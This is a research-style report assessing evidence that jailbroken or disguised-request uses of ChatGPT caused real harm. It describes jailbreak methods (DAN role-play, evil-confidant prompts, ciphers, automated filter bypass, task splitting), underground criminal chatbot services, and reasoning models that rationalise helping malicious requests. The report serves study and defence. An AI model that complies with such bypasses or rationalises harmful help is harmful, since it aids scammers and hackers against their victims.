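# Real-world harm caused by jailbroken ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

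## What is a jailbreak, and what would show that one caused harm?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers questions and writes text and computer code. The American company OpenAI released it in November 2022 and has trained it to decline requests that could help someone do harm. Within months users were trading ways around those refusals, which they called jailbreaks, after the practice of bypassing Apple's restrictions on the iPhone to install other apps. The Bloomberg journalist Rachel Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, described a student who ran a website where visitors posted jailbreak prompts and voted on how well they worked. Much of this was for fun. One professor, for example, used a jailbreak to get a basketball forecast that ChatGPT had resisted giving him. Other prompts drew out directions for building weapons. Showing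 that someone was then hurt takes different evidence from showing that the prompt worked.

### How ChatGPT declines a request

OpenAI uses layers of safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026), its safety statement about the GPT-6 Astra model, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run alongside it, and the detection and disruption of abuse after the fact.

According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse "instructions, tactics, or planning that could meaningfully enable violence" but to still discuss violence for historical or educational reasons, leaving out the operational detail. The intended response is therefore often a partial answer, and a chat log in which ChatGPT discusses poisons is not by itself evidence that anything failed.

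The filters are separate programs that read both prompts and answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release, describes a two-step version. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a second model identifies what kind of threat, if any, the answer poses and blocks high-risk answers. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier tracks patterns inside the model and can pause an answer partway through while a further check runs. A request for a scam letter falls outside both subjects, so this two-step filter would not stop it.

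Account enforcement is slower. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and trained staff review it in context. OpenAI can then cut off the user, or tell the police if it judges that a threat to other people is imminent and credible.

A prompt that gets past one of these layers can still fail at another. The main jailbreak tests that OpenAI reports are run on the model alone, with the production filters off, so a prompt that succeeds there may still fail in the app. The layers also change over time. Metz reported that a role-play prompt which got lock-picking instructions from the original ChatGPT worked only occasionally on the next model, GPT-4.

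### Four routes to harmful help

OpenAI defines jailbreaks as "adversarial prompts designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance". The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines them slightly more broadly, as attacks through the prompt that aim to get round restrictions on the model's output, whether or not the result is harmful. The basketball forecast fits NIST's definition better than OpenAI's. Both definitions cover input written to make a model give help that its safeguards would otherwise refuse, and this report uses "jailbreak" in that sense.

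A survey of attacks and defences, *SoK* (2026), puts the idea formally. Start with a harmful prompt $P_{harm}$ that the model would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ to it, which gives the jailbreak prompt $P_j = T(P_{harm})$, and the model returns a response $R$. The jailbreak succeeds if

$$Judge(R, P_{harm}) = true,$$

that is, if the response fulfils the intent of the *original* prompt. The comparison leaves out $P_j$ because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. This has a practical consequence. Someone who wants to pick a lock, asks for a burglar story and gets a burglar story with no usable account of the lock has not jailbroken anything.

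The definition also requires that the model would have refused the plain request. A researcher can check this by sending it, but in a criminal case there may be no record that anyone did.

Users can get harmful help from a chatbot without a jailbreak. Suppose a chatbot has instructions never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel, but four readers find out anyway. The first uses a jailbreak, ordering the chatbot to play a character who has no rules. The second makes a disguised request, asking the forbidden question under a false purpose by claiming to be the book's proofreader. The third makes building-block requests, which are each harmless alone. She asks for a translation of the Latin note in chapter nine and a summary of the train timetable, then works out the murderer herself. The fourth gets an unresisted answer, meaning that he asks directly and the chatbot tells him without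 any resistance to overcome.

Criminals do make building-block requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), one of its threat reports on accounts it has banned, describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests for malicious code the models refused. He then asked for components that also have innocent uses and, OpenAI judged, probably assembled them elsewhere. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that an attacker who splits a task this way doesn't need to trick the model, because each piece is benign. It is hard to count this as a bypass, even if deliberately splitting a task after a refusal is arguably evasion, because the model isn't supposed to refuse any single request in the series, and ordinary programmers ask the same questions every day.

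*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) documents that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can generate their own justifications for helping with malicious requests, even when the user has attempted no deception. In one example, the model's reasoning flagged a request about stealing credit card information as a problem, then included an assumption that the purpose was security work, and the model went ahead. The finding concerns reasoning models in general rather than ChatGPT, but it shows why a harmful answer is poor evidence that the user tricked the model.

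The count of jailbreak harms depends heavily on whether disguised requests count as jailbreaks. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) defines a jailbreak broadly, as any harmful request wrapped in framing such as role-play or a hypothetical, because the harmful intent has not changed. Under that definition, a man who disguises a harmful request with a one-line lie about his job has jailbroken ChatGPT. A narrow definition covers only prompts engineered to defeat the model's training, like those on the student's website, and would exclude his lie. The broad definition is more useful for finding out whether OpenAI's safeguards failed, and the narrow one for finding out whether the trade in jailbreak prompts did damage. "Bypass" is a convenient word for both, as long as the two are counted separately.

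Disguised requests are also the harder of the two to recognise, because a novelist and a poisoner can type the same sentence about the same poison, and only evidence from outside the chat can distinguish them. A broad count therefore includes some cases in which the prompt was ordinary and was identified only by what investigators later learned about the person.

### The five-part test

To say that a bypass of ChatGPT caused harm is to make five claims at once:

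1. Someone used an OpenAI model.
2. That person got past a safeguard, by a jailbreak or a disguised request.
3. The person used what the model produced.
4. Harm to people, property or data followed.
5. Without the model, the harm would have been smaller or less likely.

The first claim covers every version of ChatGPT, OpenAI models reached through the API (the interface that lets other companies' software use them), and OpenAI models inside Microsoft products such as Copilot. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* mentions Amazon Web Services as another outlet, which counts here as API access. Chatbots built on other companies' models do not count, even if a witness calls them "ChatGPT".

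It can be hard to identify which model contributed to a harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different AI models at different stages of one operation. Evidence that an offender had a ChatGPT account therefore does not show that ChatGPT produced the part that caused harm. Tracing API use to one person can also be hard, because OpenAI's direct customer is often a business with many users of its own. That business can attach an identifier that lets OpenAI trace behaviour to one end user, but not every customer will have done so.

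The second claim excludes building-block requests and unresisted answers because neither is evidence about bypasses. Either can still lead to a death or a large theft, and an unresisted answer may reflect worse on the product than a jailbreak does.

Use and harm need separate proof because many people collect instructions they never follow. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards than about repeated help, because it expects that an attacker would need tailored troubleshooting over many steps. Requiring harm to people, property or data also excludes most of what made jailbreaks famous, including offensive poems and screenshots people posted for laughs.

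The fifth claim concerns the model's counterfactual contribution, which is how much its help added to what the person could have done without it. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, included a similar comparison in a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that makes a present-day model find it scores zero, because every scanner now detects it.

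A model can contribute to harm without giving an attacker new capabilities, because it can help him work faster or reach victims whose language he does not speak. In its 2025 threat report, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the malware developer capabilities he could not have got from public resources. That finding does not rule out gains in speed or reach. In the same report, OpenAI described a group of Chinese-language operators as seeking "incremental efficiency" in their phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malware). If efficiency lets an attacker reach twice as many people, the model has made a real contribution, even if the technique is ordinary.

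The test is about causation, not blame. Someone who would have committed the same crime without ChatGPT is no less guilty, and OpenAI may still have had a duty to stop him.

### An invented fraud case

Suppose a man advertises flats he does not own and collects deposits on them. He asks ChatGPT for a message pressing a would-be tenant to pay before a viewing, and admits it is for a scam. ChatGPT refuses. He starts again, claiming to write training material for a bank's fraud department, and gets a polished message. He sends it to 200 people. Four of them pay $900 each, and he disappears with the money.

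In the chat log, an OpenAI model refuses a request and then complies when the request is disguised. The victims' phones hold the same message, word for word, and their bank statements show the loss. This evidence satisfies four parts of the test and is better than what is likely to be available in most real cases.

The police then search his laptop and find messages he wrote himself the year before, when he ran the same fraud on another 200 people and four of them paid the same deposit. On this evidence, ChatGPT only saved him a few minutes of typing. The case fails the fifth part, although a headline saying that a criminal tricked ChatGPT and robbed four people would be accurate.

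If his old messages had been in clumsy English and only one person had paid, the model's apparent contribution would be three victims and $2,700. Real scammers do want help with their English. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes some who used ChatGPT for messages that might be more engaging and "less obviously non-native". Even so, the difference between one payer and four, in batches of 200, could easily be luck. And if another chatbot would have written the same message without refusing, his old messages are the wrong comparison, since he would probably have used that chatbot instead. In practice, the usual verdict on the fifth part will be "not shown", which is weaker than "shown to be zero".

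### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table ranks six kinds of evidence, the most useful at the top, and rates each at its best.

| Evidence | OpenAI model used | Safeguard bypassed | Output used | Harm followed | Less harm without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs in court | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Forensic recovery from devices | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
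| Police statements | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| Company reports | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Interviews | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Press tests | Tester's chat only | Tester's chat only | None | None | None |

Chat logs are the best evidence of a jailbreak because they show the plain request, the refusal, the new wording and the answer in order. A complete log is much stronger evidence than an excerpt in a lawsuit, because a lawyer chose the excerpt and may have left out earlier refusals. Data recovered from a seized phone or computer is better for linking an answer to an act, for instance by matching generated code to the program that did the damage. It is weaker evidence of the bypass, since a browser history can show that someone opened ChatGPT but not what they typed.

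This report ranks police statements above company reports because police investigate the harm itself, though that ranking is debatable. A police summary saying that a suspect "asked ChatGPT" leaves open whether the model refused at any point, which a company can often determine from its own records. But the company cannot see what happens outside its product. OpenAI wrote that it could not independently verify anything the malware developer did off its platform. In another case, it banned Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with an attack on South Korean diplomatic missions, and found no evidence that its models had generated the malicious programs in that attack. Outsiders can sometimes supply some of the missing information. For example, at least one email address behind the Chinese-language accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI also has an obvious interest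 in concluding that its product made little difference, and it can describe only the misuse it has detected, so undetected misuse is one of several gaps in the public record.

Interviews are the most direct way to learn what a person would have done instead, but the answers may be unreliable because a defendant gains by blaming the chatbot and a hacker may gain by boasting about it. Press tests rank last as evidence of harm. Metz reported in 2023 that ChatGPT would explain lock-picking if it first took on the role of an evil confidant, which showed that the bypass worked at the time but not whether it led to any burglaries.

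No kind of evidence rates as strong on the fifth part. Experiments can measure how much a model helps people on average, but nobody can observe what a particular offender would have done without ChatGPT. The nearest substitute is a record of what the offender knew, owned and had tried before the chat, such as the folder on the fraudster's laptop.

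## What did people get from jailbreaking ChatGPT?

The best-known early jailbreak told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) counted how often five terms related to such attacks appeared in about 66,000 posts scraped from Reddit's ChatGPT and OpenAI forums in March 2023, and DAN was by far the most common.

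People arguably jailbroke ChatGPT mostly as a game. Alex Albert, the student who ran the jailbreak website, told Metz that getting an answer the model would otherwise withhold felt like unlocking the next level of a video game. The answers he got included detailed instructions for turning all humans into paperclips. He also jailbroke ChatGPT to imitate Ernest Hemingway, which it does without a jailbreak, because he thought the jailbroken prose was terser. Jenna Burrell, research director at the non-profit Data & Society, saw a lot of "playful hacker behavior" and compared it to the phone hacking of the 1950s. One prompt could get GPT-4 to give directions for making a Molotov cocktail, but Metz's article doesn't describe anyone using them.

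Users' own accounts of their motives are more mixed. In a survey of roughly 900 chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 13.4% said they had jailbroken a chatbot for entertainment, 14.2% to explore its limits and 13.2% to get specific information. Those who wanted information did not necessarily want to hurt anyone, since chatbots also withhold harmless answers such as the basketball forecast.

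### Prompts in the wild

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic collection of jailbreak prompts in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 6,387 ChatGPT prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets between late December 2022 and early May 2023. Users had marked 666 of them as jailbreaks. Three people who checked a sample agreed almost perfectly on which prompts were jailbreaks.

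Some users jailbroke ChatGPT only to get shocking text. One family of prompts, which circulated mainly on Discord, required profanity in every sentence. An automated toxicity filter flagged more than 20% of the replies to it, compared with 1% for the original DAN family. In one reply to a question about joint pain, the model swore at the user and suggested chopping off their arms as an alternative to painkillers.

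The team then measured how well the prompts worked. They took 13 "forbidden scenarios" from OpenAI's usage policy at the time, ranging from malware, fraud and physical harm to political lobbying and legal, financial or health advice, and used GPT-4 to write 30 questions for each. They put every question to each model five times with each of 24 jailbreak prompts, for a total of 46,800 attempts per model. An attempt succeeded if the response answered the question and failed if it refused or only described the topic.

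Two of the prompts succeeded about 99% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both had been online for more than 100 days. That is the figure people remember, but it belongs to the best prompts. The results for GPT-4 vary a lot by scenario:

| Share of questions GPT-4 answered | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 1.3% | 52.1% | 100% |
| Fraud | 9.3% | 61.6% | 99.2% |
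| Legal opinion | 80.0% | 87.6% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 97.3% | 93.6% | 100% |
| All 13 scenarios | 44.2% | 68.9% | 99.9% |

GPT-4 answered 44% of the questions without a jailbreak, because OpenAI's policy banned many uses that the model had never learned to refuse. For lobbying, the average jailbreak made an answer slightly less likely. Jailbreaks mattered mainly in scenarios such as illegal activity and fraud, where the safeguards had mostly held without them. OpenAI's separate moderation filter would not have helped much, since adding it to GPT-3.5 lowered the average success rate by only three percentage points.

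This success rate measures whether a model answers, which covers only the first two parts of the five-part test. GPT-4 wrote the questions, researchers submitted them, and nobody acted on the answers.

Shen and colleagues also found that most families of prompts appeared on Reddit first and reached the websites about 20 days later. In spring 2023, however, some began to originate on Discord, where users need an invitation link to join a server. One family appeared only on Discord, and its users asked each other not to repost the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Public collections of jailbreaks therefore miss some of the prompts that users most wanted to keep working.

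### Two million conversations

A collection of prompts can't show how often people used them. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) instead looked at 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. Most were ordinary chats, but some came from model-testing events at the hacker conference DEF CON, and others from a site that encouraged people to share their wildest ChatGPT conversations.

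The researchers looked for jailbreaks using software that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the chatbot scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user did. They counted 36,288 successes, or 1.6% of the conversations, and 73,941 failures.

Creo and colleagues chose this odd definition of a jailbreak because intent is hard to measure at that scale. A user who trades obscenities with a chatbot counts as having jailbroken it, while someone who politely poses as a toxicologist and gets calm, accurate instructions for a poisoning would probably count as normal. The 1.6% is closer to an estimate of how often both sides were offensive than of how often a safeguard failed, so the actual rate of bypasses could be higher or lower.

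Creo and colleagues then compared about 104,000 of the conversations on 12 measures of complexity, such as length, vocabulary and readability. Jailbreaks were barely more complex than ordinary chats. Of 36 comparisons, 33 showed negligible differences, and the other three showed only that successful jailbreaks were a little longer and more repetitive. Shen and colleagues had found a much larger difference in length on Reddit, where the average jailbreak prompt ran to about 500 tokens (word fragments) and the average ordinary prompt to about 180. The results probably differ because a toxicity filter mostly finds people typing crude requests, while a jailbreak forum collects carefully engineered ones.

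Only one dataset covered a long enough period to show change. In it, users stayed about as toxic, but the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Shen and colleagues tested the March versions of both models, so their 99% figure applies to systems that OpenAI changed within months.

Creo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users' jailbreaks have reached a limit in sophistication and that defenders do not face an endless arms race. The evidence for this limit is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because a sophisticated jailbreak written in clean language would have been classified as "normal". The evidence that offensive replies fell is stronger, but a model can become more polite without becoming harder to misuse.

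### Empty jailbreaks

Even when a jailbreak gets past a refusal, the answer may not be useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, examined a claim that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The original paper included the start of an answer that looked like bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full answers, they found no actionable information about explosives.

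Many earlier tests had counted any response without a refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues proposed a stricter score, which a language model assigns after reading the question and the answer:

$$score = (1 - refused) \times \frac{specific + convincing}{2}$$

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that complies but is entirely vague and unconvincing scores 0, the same as a refusal. To check the scoring, the team paid people to rate 1,361 responses. Scoring responses by searching for refusal phrases overrated them by an average of 0.48 on the same scale, while the new score was off by about 0.01.

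Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreak methods on 313 forbidden questions. Only two methods averaged above 0.5 on GPT-4o, and the better of them reached 0.74. The most effective methods used a second language model to rewrite or argue for the request. When the researchers took the best result for each question, the average on GPT-4o rose to 0.95. Most of the methods worked poorly, but someone patient enough to try them all could still jailbreak the model easily.

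The answers were poor partly because jailbreaks made the models less capable. Souly and colleagues showed this in two experiments. They first applied the jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model already stripped of its safety training, so any change in its answers had to come from ability rather than refusals. They then gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions wrapped in the same jailbreaks. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to damage the answers most.

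Souly and colleagues deliberately picked questions that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, which made the answers easy to grade and safe to publish. As a result, even a model with a perfect score would often have saved its user only an hour's reading.

More recent work largely supports the scoring method. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated graders with human judgements on two datasets, and StrongREJECT came second on both, with 89.5% and 93.0% agreement. One dataset consists of 330 answers from GPT-4o mini. None were refusals, but human judges had labelled only 73 as successful jailbreaks.

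A convincing answer can also be wrong, and StrongREJECT often fails to detect the errors. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) assembled 154 answers in which models appeared to help but deliberately included errors. StrongREJECT's rubric accepted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues' alternative breaks an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence on each one, and checks that the steps come in a workable order. They used it to regrade multi-step answers that four existing benchmarks had labelled as successes. It rejected 26 of 51 answers from one benchmark, 17 of 49 from another, 15 of 68 from a third and none of the 77 from the fourth, or about 24% overall.

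The samples are small, and nobody independently checked which was right when the new method and the old labels disagreed. The method is also still too lenient in places. It accepted 42% of the deliberately wrong answers and passed instructions as vague as "drill a hole", so the true share of useless answers could be higher than 24%. Useless answers can still cause harm, since a person who follows bad instructions for something dangerous can get hurt.

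### How much ability survives a jailbreak

Researchers call the loss of answer quality under a jailbreak the "jailbreak tax". For a while it offered some comfort, because attackers who got past the safeguard often got a worse answer. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and two colleagues, all at Anthropic, tested whether this still holds for stronger models. They used five of the company's Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much more capable Opus 4.6.

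The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had been attacking real safeguards. Nineteen of these hide the request in a cipher, for instance by turning letters into chess moves. The researchers used five sets of harmless multiple-choice biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. For each pairing of jailbreak and question set, they tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best result, assuming that a real attacker would also experiment.

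Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. A model that normally gets 80 out of 100 questions right would get about 54 right with Haiku's loss and 74 with Opus's. Much of the difference came from the ciphers, which the weaker models often failed to decode, so they never reached the biology. Jailbreaks that use role-play or planted instructions, the ones most like DAN, reduced accuracy by less than 10% for every model above Haiku.

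Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which produced the most worrying result, is an automated search for a string of text that gets a question past the filters when an attacker puts it in front. Opus 4.6 lost about 2% of its accuracy at maximum effort under this jailbreak. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the jailbreak got past Anthropic's filter 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

It is no longer reasonable to assume that a jailbroken answer from a leading model is a bad one, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this assumption when they argue that a model is safe. The danger of a jailbreak therefore depends more on what the model can do. In earlier measurements by Nikolić and colleagues, the loss in performance from jailbreaking ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%. The largest losses came from attacks such as PAIR, one of the methods that Souly and colleagues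 had rated most effective.

Other earlier findings still hold. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters, so attackers can't benefit from them even if they would barely reduce a model's performance. Losses were also larger on questions that require reasoning. The average loss across the models was 21.8% on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the set that relies most on recall. In a preliminary test in which Opus 4.6 had to carry out a longer task by itself, the average loss was 40%. Zhu and colleagues did not test any OpenAI models. The pattern probably applies to those models too, since nothing about decoding a cipher is specific to Claude, but this is an inference. People who pasted DAN prompts into ChatGPT in 2023 were using GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4, so the older findings are more relevant to what they got.

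### Jailbroken chatbots for sale

Some people clearly had malicious uses in mind. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, covering ChatGPT's release to October 2023. They found 14 services that sold access to chatbots, or prompts for them, for writing malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They also found 198 publicly accessible projects that would do at least one of these things on Poe and FlowGPT, ordinary platforms where anyone can set up a custom chatbot. They call both kinds "Malla".

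Of the 198 projects, 174 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and six used its GPT-4. Lin and colleagues traced or inferred the model behind seven of the paid services. Three ran on GPT-3.5, at least two of them with jailbreak prompts. Another three used older OpenAI models that would write malicious material without a jailbreak, and these services stopped working when OpenAI retired the models in January 2024. The seventh used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Of the seven, only the GPT-3.5 services could be evidence about jailbreaking.

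A paid product could offer little more than a free prompt. EscapeGPT cost about $65 a month. Lin and colleagues extracted its hidden instructions, which cast the model as an "evil confidant", much like a free prompt on Albert's website and the role in Metz's lock-picking example.

The only income figure is for WormGPT, the most notorious of the services. Lin and colleagues found $28,325 in payments to two cryptocurrency addresses it used, made between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They could not establish which model WormGPT ran on, so the money may be unrelated to ChatGPT. They paid for access and never received it, and other buyers made the same complaint on forums. The payments show that people were willing to pay for a criminal chatbot, but they are poor evidence that buyers got one.

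The services that did work varied widely. Two-thirds of EscapeGPT's answers to requests for malicious code contained code that compiled, and the scanning service VirusTotal flagged none of it. For XXXGPT, which also ran on GPT-3.5, the figure was 5%. Lin and colleagues asked nine services for programs to exploit two known software flaws and got 50 attempts, of which 22 compiled and none worked on the real target. A few basic attacks succeeded on a deliberately vulnerable training system. The phishing emails were no better than what criminals already had. In a test, 83 people recognised 78% of the chatbot-written emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The test left out sender addresses and links, which often give real phishing emails away.

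The FlowGPT projects averaged about 10,600 uses each, nearly three times the average for a sample of popular ordinary projects on the site. But a use could be anything from an attempted crime to a curious visitor typing one question.

Lin and colleagues also looked for the chatbots' output in real attacks. VirusTotal had no earlier record of any of the malicious code they had generated, and none of 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages closely matched what the chatbots had produced. This search could easily have missed real cases, because a chatbot words its answer differently each time and the buyers would have typed their own requests.

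## What have OpenAI's own reports on misuse found?

OpenAI can read what its users type, whereas Lin and colleagues had no access to buyers' private conversations and had to look for criminal chatbots' output elsewhere. Since February 2024, OpenAI has published threat reports on people it has banned. By October 2025, it had counted more than 40 networks, meaning groups of accounts that appeared to work together.

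OpenAI's first report covered groups linked to governments. Later reports added covert influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who runs them. Scam networks were included from February 2025. In June 2025 OpenAI described people who generated tailored résumés in bulk for deceptive job applications. Since the summer of 2026 it has also published reports on single cases. OpenAI has exposed 30 influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

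OpenAI does not describe a jailbreak prompt like DAN in any of the cases below. The models refused some direct requests, and the users mostly settled for help that looked innocent or did the refused part without ChatGPT.

### How OpenAI finds its cases

Many of the prompts in these cases would not look suspicious on their own. OpenAI places requests to translate text, change code or build a website in a "gray zone", where only the context separates abuse from ordinary work. Its investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour across accounts.

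OpenAI also gets leads from outside the company. WhatsApp supplied the lead for *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), and a different Cambodian scam operation sent one of its bulk text messages to an OpenAI investigator. Some users carelessly reveal what they do. In a romance scam, OpenAI found people who had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer".

This way of working probably catches organisations more easily than individuals. A team that keeps office hours, returns to the same code and posts the results in public leaves far more traces than someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT once and acts on the answer. The lack of jailbreaks in the threat reports is therefore weak evidence about lone offenders. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. For example, it describes its findings on Chinese government users as based on a selection of its disruptions. The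 count of 40 networks therefore doesn't measure the rate of misuse.

### Three hacking cases

The October 2025 report has three case studies on hacking. The first is about the Russian-speaking malware developer who got components from ChatGPT after it refused his direct requests. He wanted a program to control a victim's computer remotely, and tools to steal passwords and avoid detection. OpenAI connected him to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the account holders had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups. He used several accounts and kept returning to the same code, which suggested he was continuing to develop it. Some of his requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were for help automating chores such as applying for jobs.

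The models refused to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or a keylogger, which records what a victim types. OpenAI says that what he did get was "not inherently malicious". That is easy to accept for much of the list but harder for the rest, which included working code for extracting saved passwords from a browser and for hijacking the clipboard, though security testers write such code too. OpenAI summarises his requests without printing them, so an outsider can't tell whether he asked for this code openly or invented a reason. If he asked openly, these look more like answers the models gave without resistance than like building blocks. If he invented a reason, they were disguised requests, and he did bypass a safeguard in the broad sense.

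In the second case, each Korean-language account tended to stick to one job, such as setting up a private network or adapting a browser extension, and many were active in the same narrow windows of time. Some users drafted phishing emails about cryptocurrency, impersonating government bodies or financial companies. The security company Trellix had tied similar activity to the attack on South Korean diplomatic missions. The overlap fits what security researchers know about North Korean hackers, though OpenAI could not establish who the users were. It thought the same people might have been using ChatGPT while they prepared their attacks.

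The third group wrote in Chinese and used ChatGPT mainly for phishing and programming. Its targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. A typical email was short, polite and supposedly from an academic or a conference organiser. The operators asked ChatGPT to adjust the tone or use regional vocabulary, but left implausible contact details in the signature. Their programming was just as uneven, since they discussed in detail how to encrypt their traffic but used a single fixed key.

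This third case has the best evidence linking ChatGPT to actual attacks. Two security companies, Volexity and Proofpoint, had separately published research on groups whose activity overlapped with these accounts. OpenAI said that details of the code the users worked on matched malware that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick. That match, along with the email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages, makes it fairly likely that the group used ChatGPT's output in real operations. The evidence doesn't identify a particular break-in or anything the group stole, or show whether a safeguard failed.

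If one of those polite emails did lead to a stolen password, ChatGPT contributed to a real harm, but it was not jailbroken in the narrow sense, because nobody needed an engineered prompt to get a conference invitation. Under the broad definition, it would count as a jailbreak only if the user had lied to the model about the email's purpose, and OpenAI mentions no such lie. The deception was in the sender's identity and the use of the email, neither of which the model could check. Training the model to resist jailbreaks would not have stopped this, but monitoring the accounts eventually did.

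### No novel capability

OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about all three groups, namely that it had no evidence its models had given them abilities beyond what was already public. This is plausible for the cases OpenAI describes, because the models had refused the most direct requests and the techniques were well known.

However, this conclusion is narrower than the fifth part of the test. OpenAI compared the model's help with everything publicly available, but no attacker has read all of it. An attacker may not know that a documented technique exists, or may not be able to get it to work. In the Chinese-language case, OpenAI lists the likely benefits as fewer language errors, faster routine code and quicker fixes when something failed.

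OpenAI also saw only part of the work. It had the developer's components but not the finished program. The Chinese-language group looked into using DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, to find targets and write to them automatically, but OpenAI could not confirm whether the group did so. If a group gets one piece from ChatGPT and the next from another model, the combination could be more serious than either company can tell from its own records.

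The finding is also more than a year old. It describes what three groups got from the models of 2025, and doesn't show what hackers can get from the much more capable models released since. Police and forensic investigations of actual break-ins are better evidence of whether hackers have since done more with ChatGPT.

### Scams

Scammers use ChatGPT largely to translate and write copy. In a job scam that OpenAI (2025) traced to Cambodia, the operators offered high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. They wrote in languages including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole, and most of their requests were for translation.

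In October 2025, OpenAI described a more elaborate scam that invited Americans by text message to join WhatsApp groups about investing. Each group appeared to include half a dozen people discussing the market, one of them an expert and the others investors of varying confidence, but the scammers had written the whole conversation and translated it from Chinese in one block. At a scam centre in Myanmar, staff used ChatGPT to allocate desks and dormitory places, and some asked it about the penalties for running online scams.

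The February 2026 report has more on victims. In an operation that OpenAI named "Date Bait", advertisements for a dating service led Indonesian men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The scammers then moved them to Telegram, where the men had to complete "tasks" that each required a larger payment than the one before. The last payment was the "kill". The scammers used ChatGPT accounts and the API, and had ChatGPT produce daily reports with an estimated kill value for each target.

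OpenAI says at one point that the Date Bait scammers were probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. In its section on impact, it says more cautiously that they may have been talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. Both of these figures come from what the scammers typed, and OpenAI says it could not verify either. In one letter, the scammers demanded 20.5 million rupiah from a victim, which OpenAI converts to $12,000. At around 16,500 rupiah to the dollar, it is closer to $1,200.

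A second operation, "False Witness", targeted fraud victims. The scammers posed as at least six fictitious law firms and as the FBI's internet crime unit, and offered to recover the victims' losses for an advance fee. They used ChatGPT to translate messages and make a fake New York bar membership card. Individual victims may have lost thousands of dollars, though this again relies on the scammers' own evidence. There is some outside confirmation in this case, since the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public warnings. The FBI said the scam targeted vulnerable people, especially the elderly.

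The network that WhatsApp reported probably operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. OpenAI published the case on 31 July 2026 and said the network ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated police to collect fake fines. The network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Users mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but total losses are unknown.

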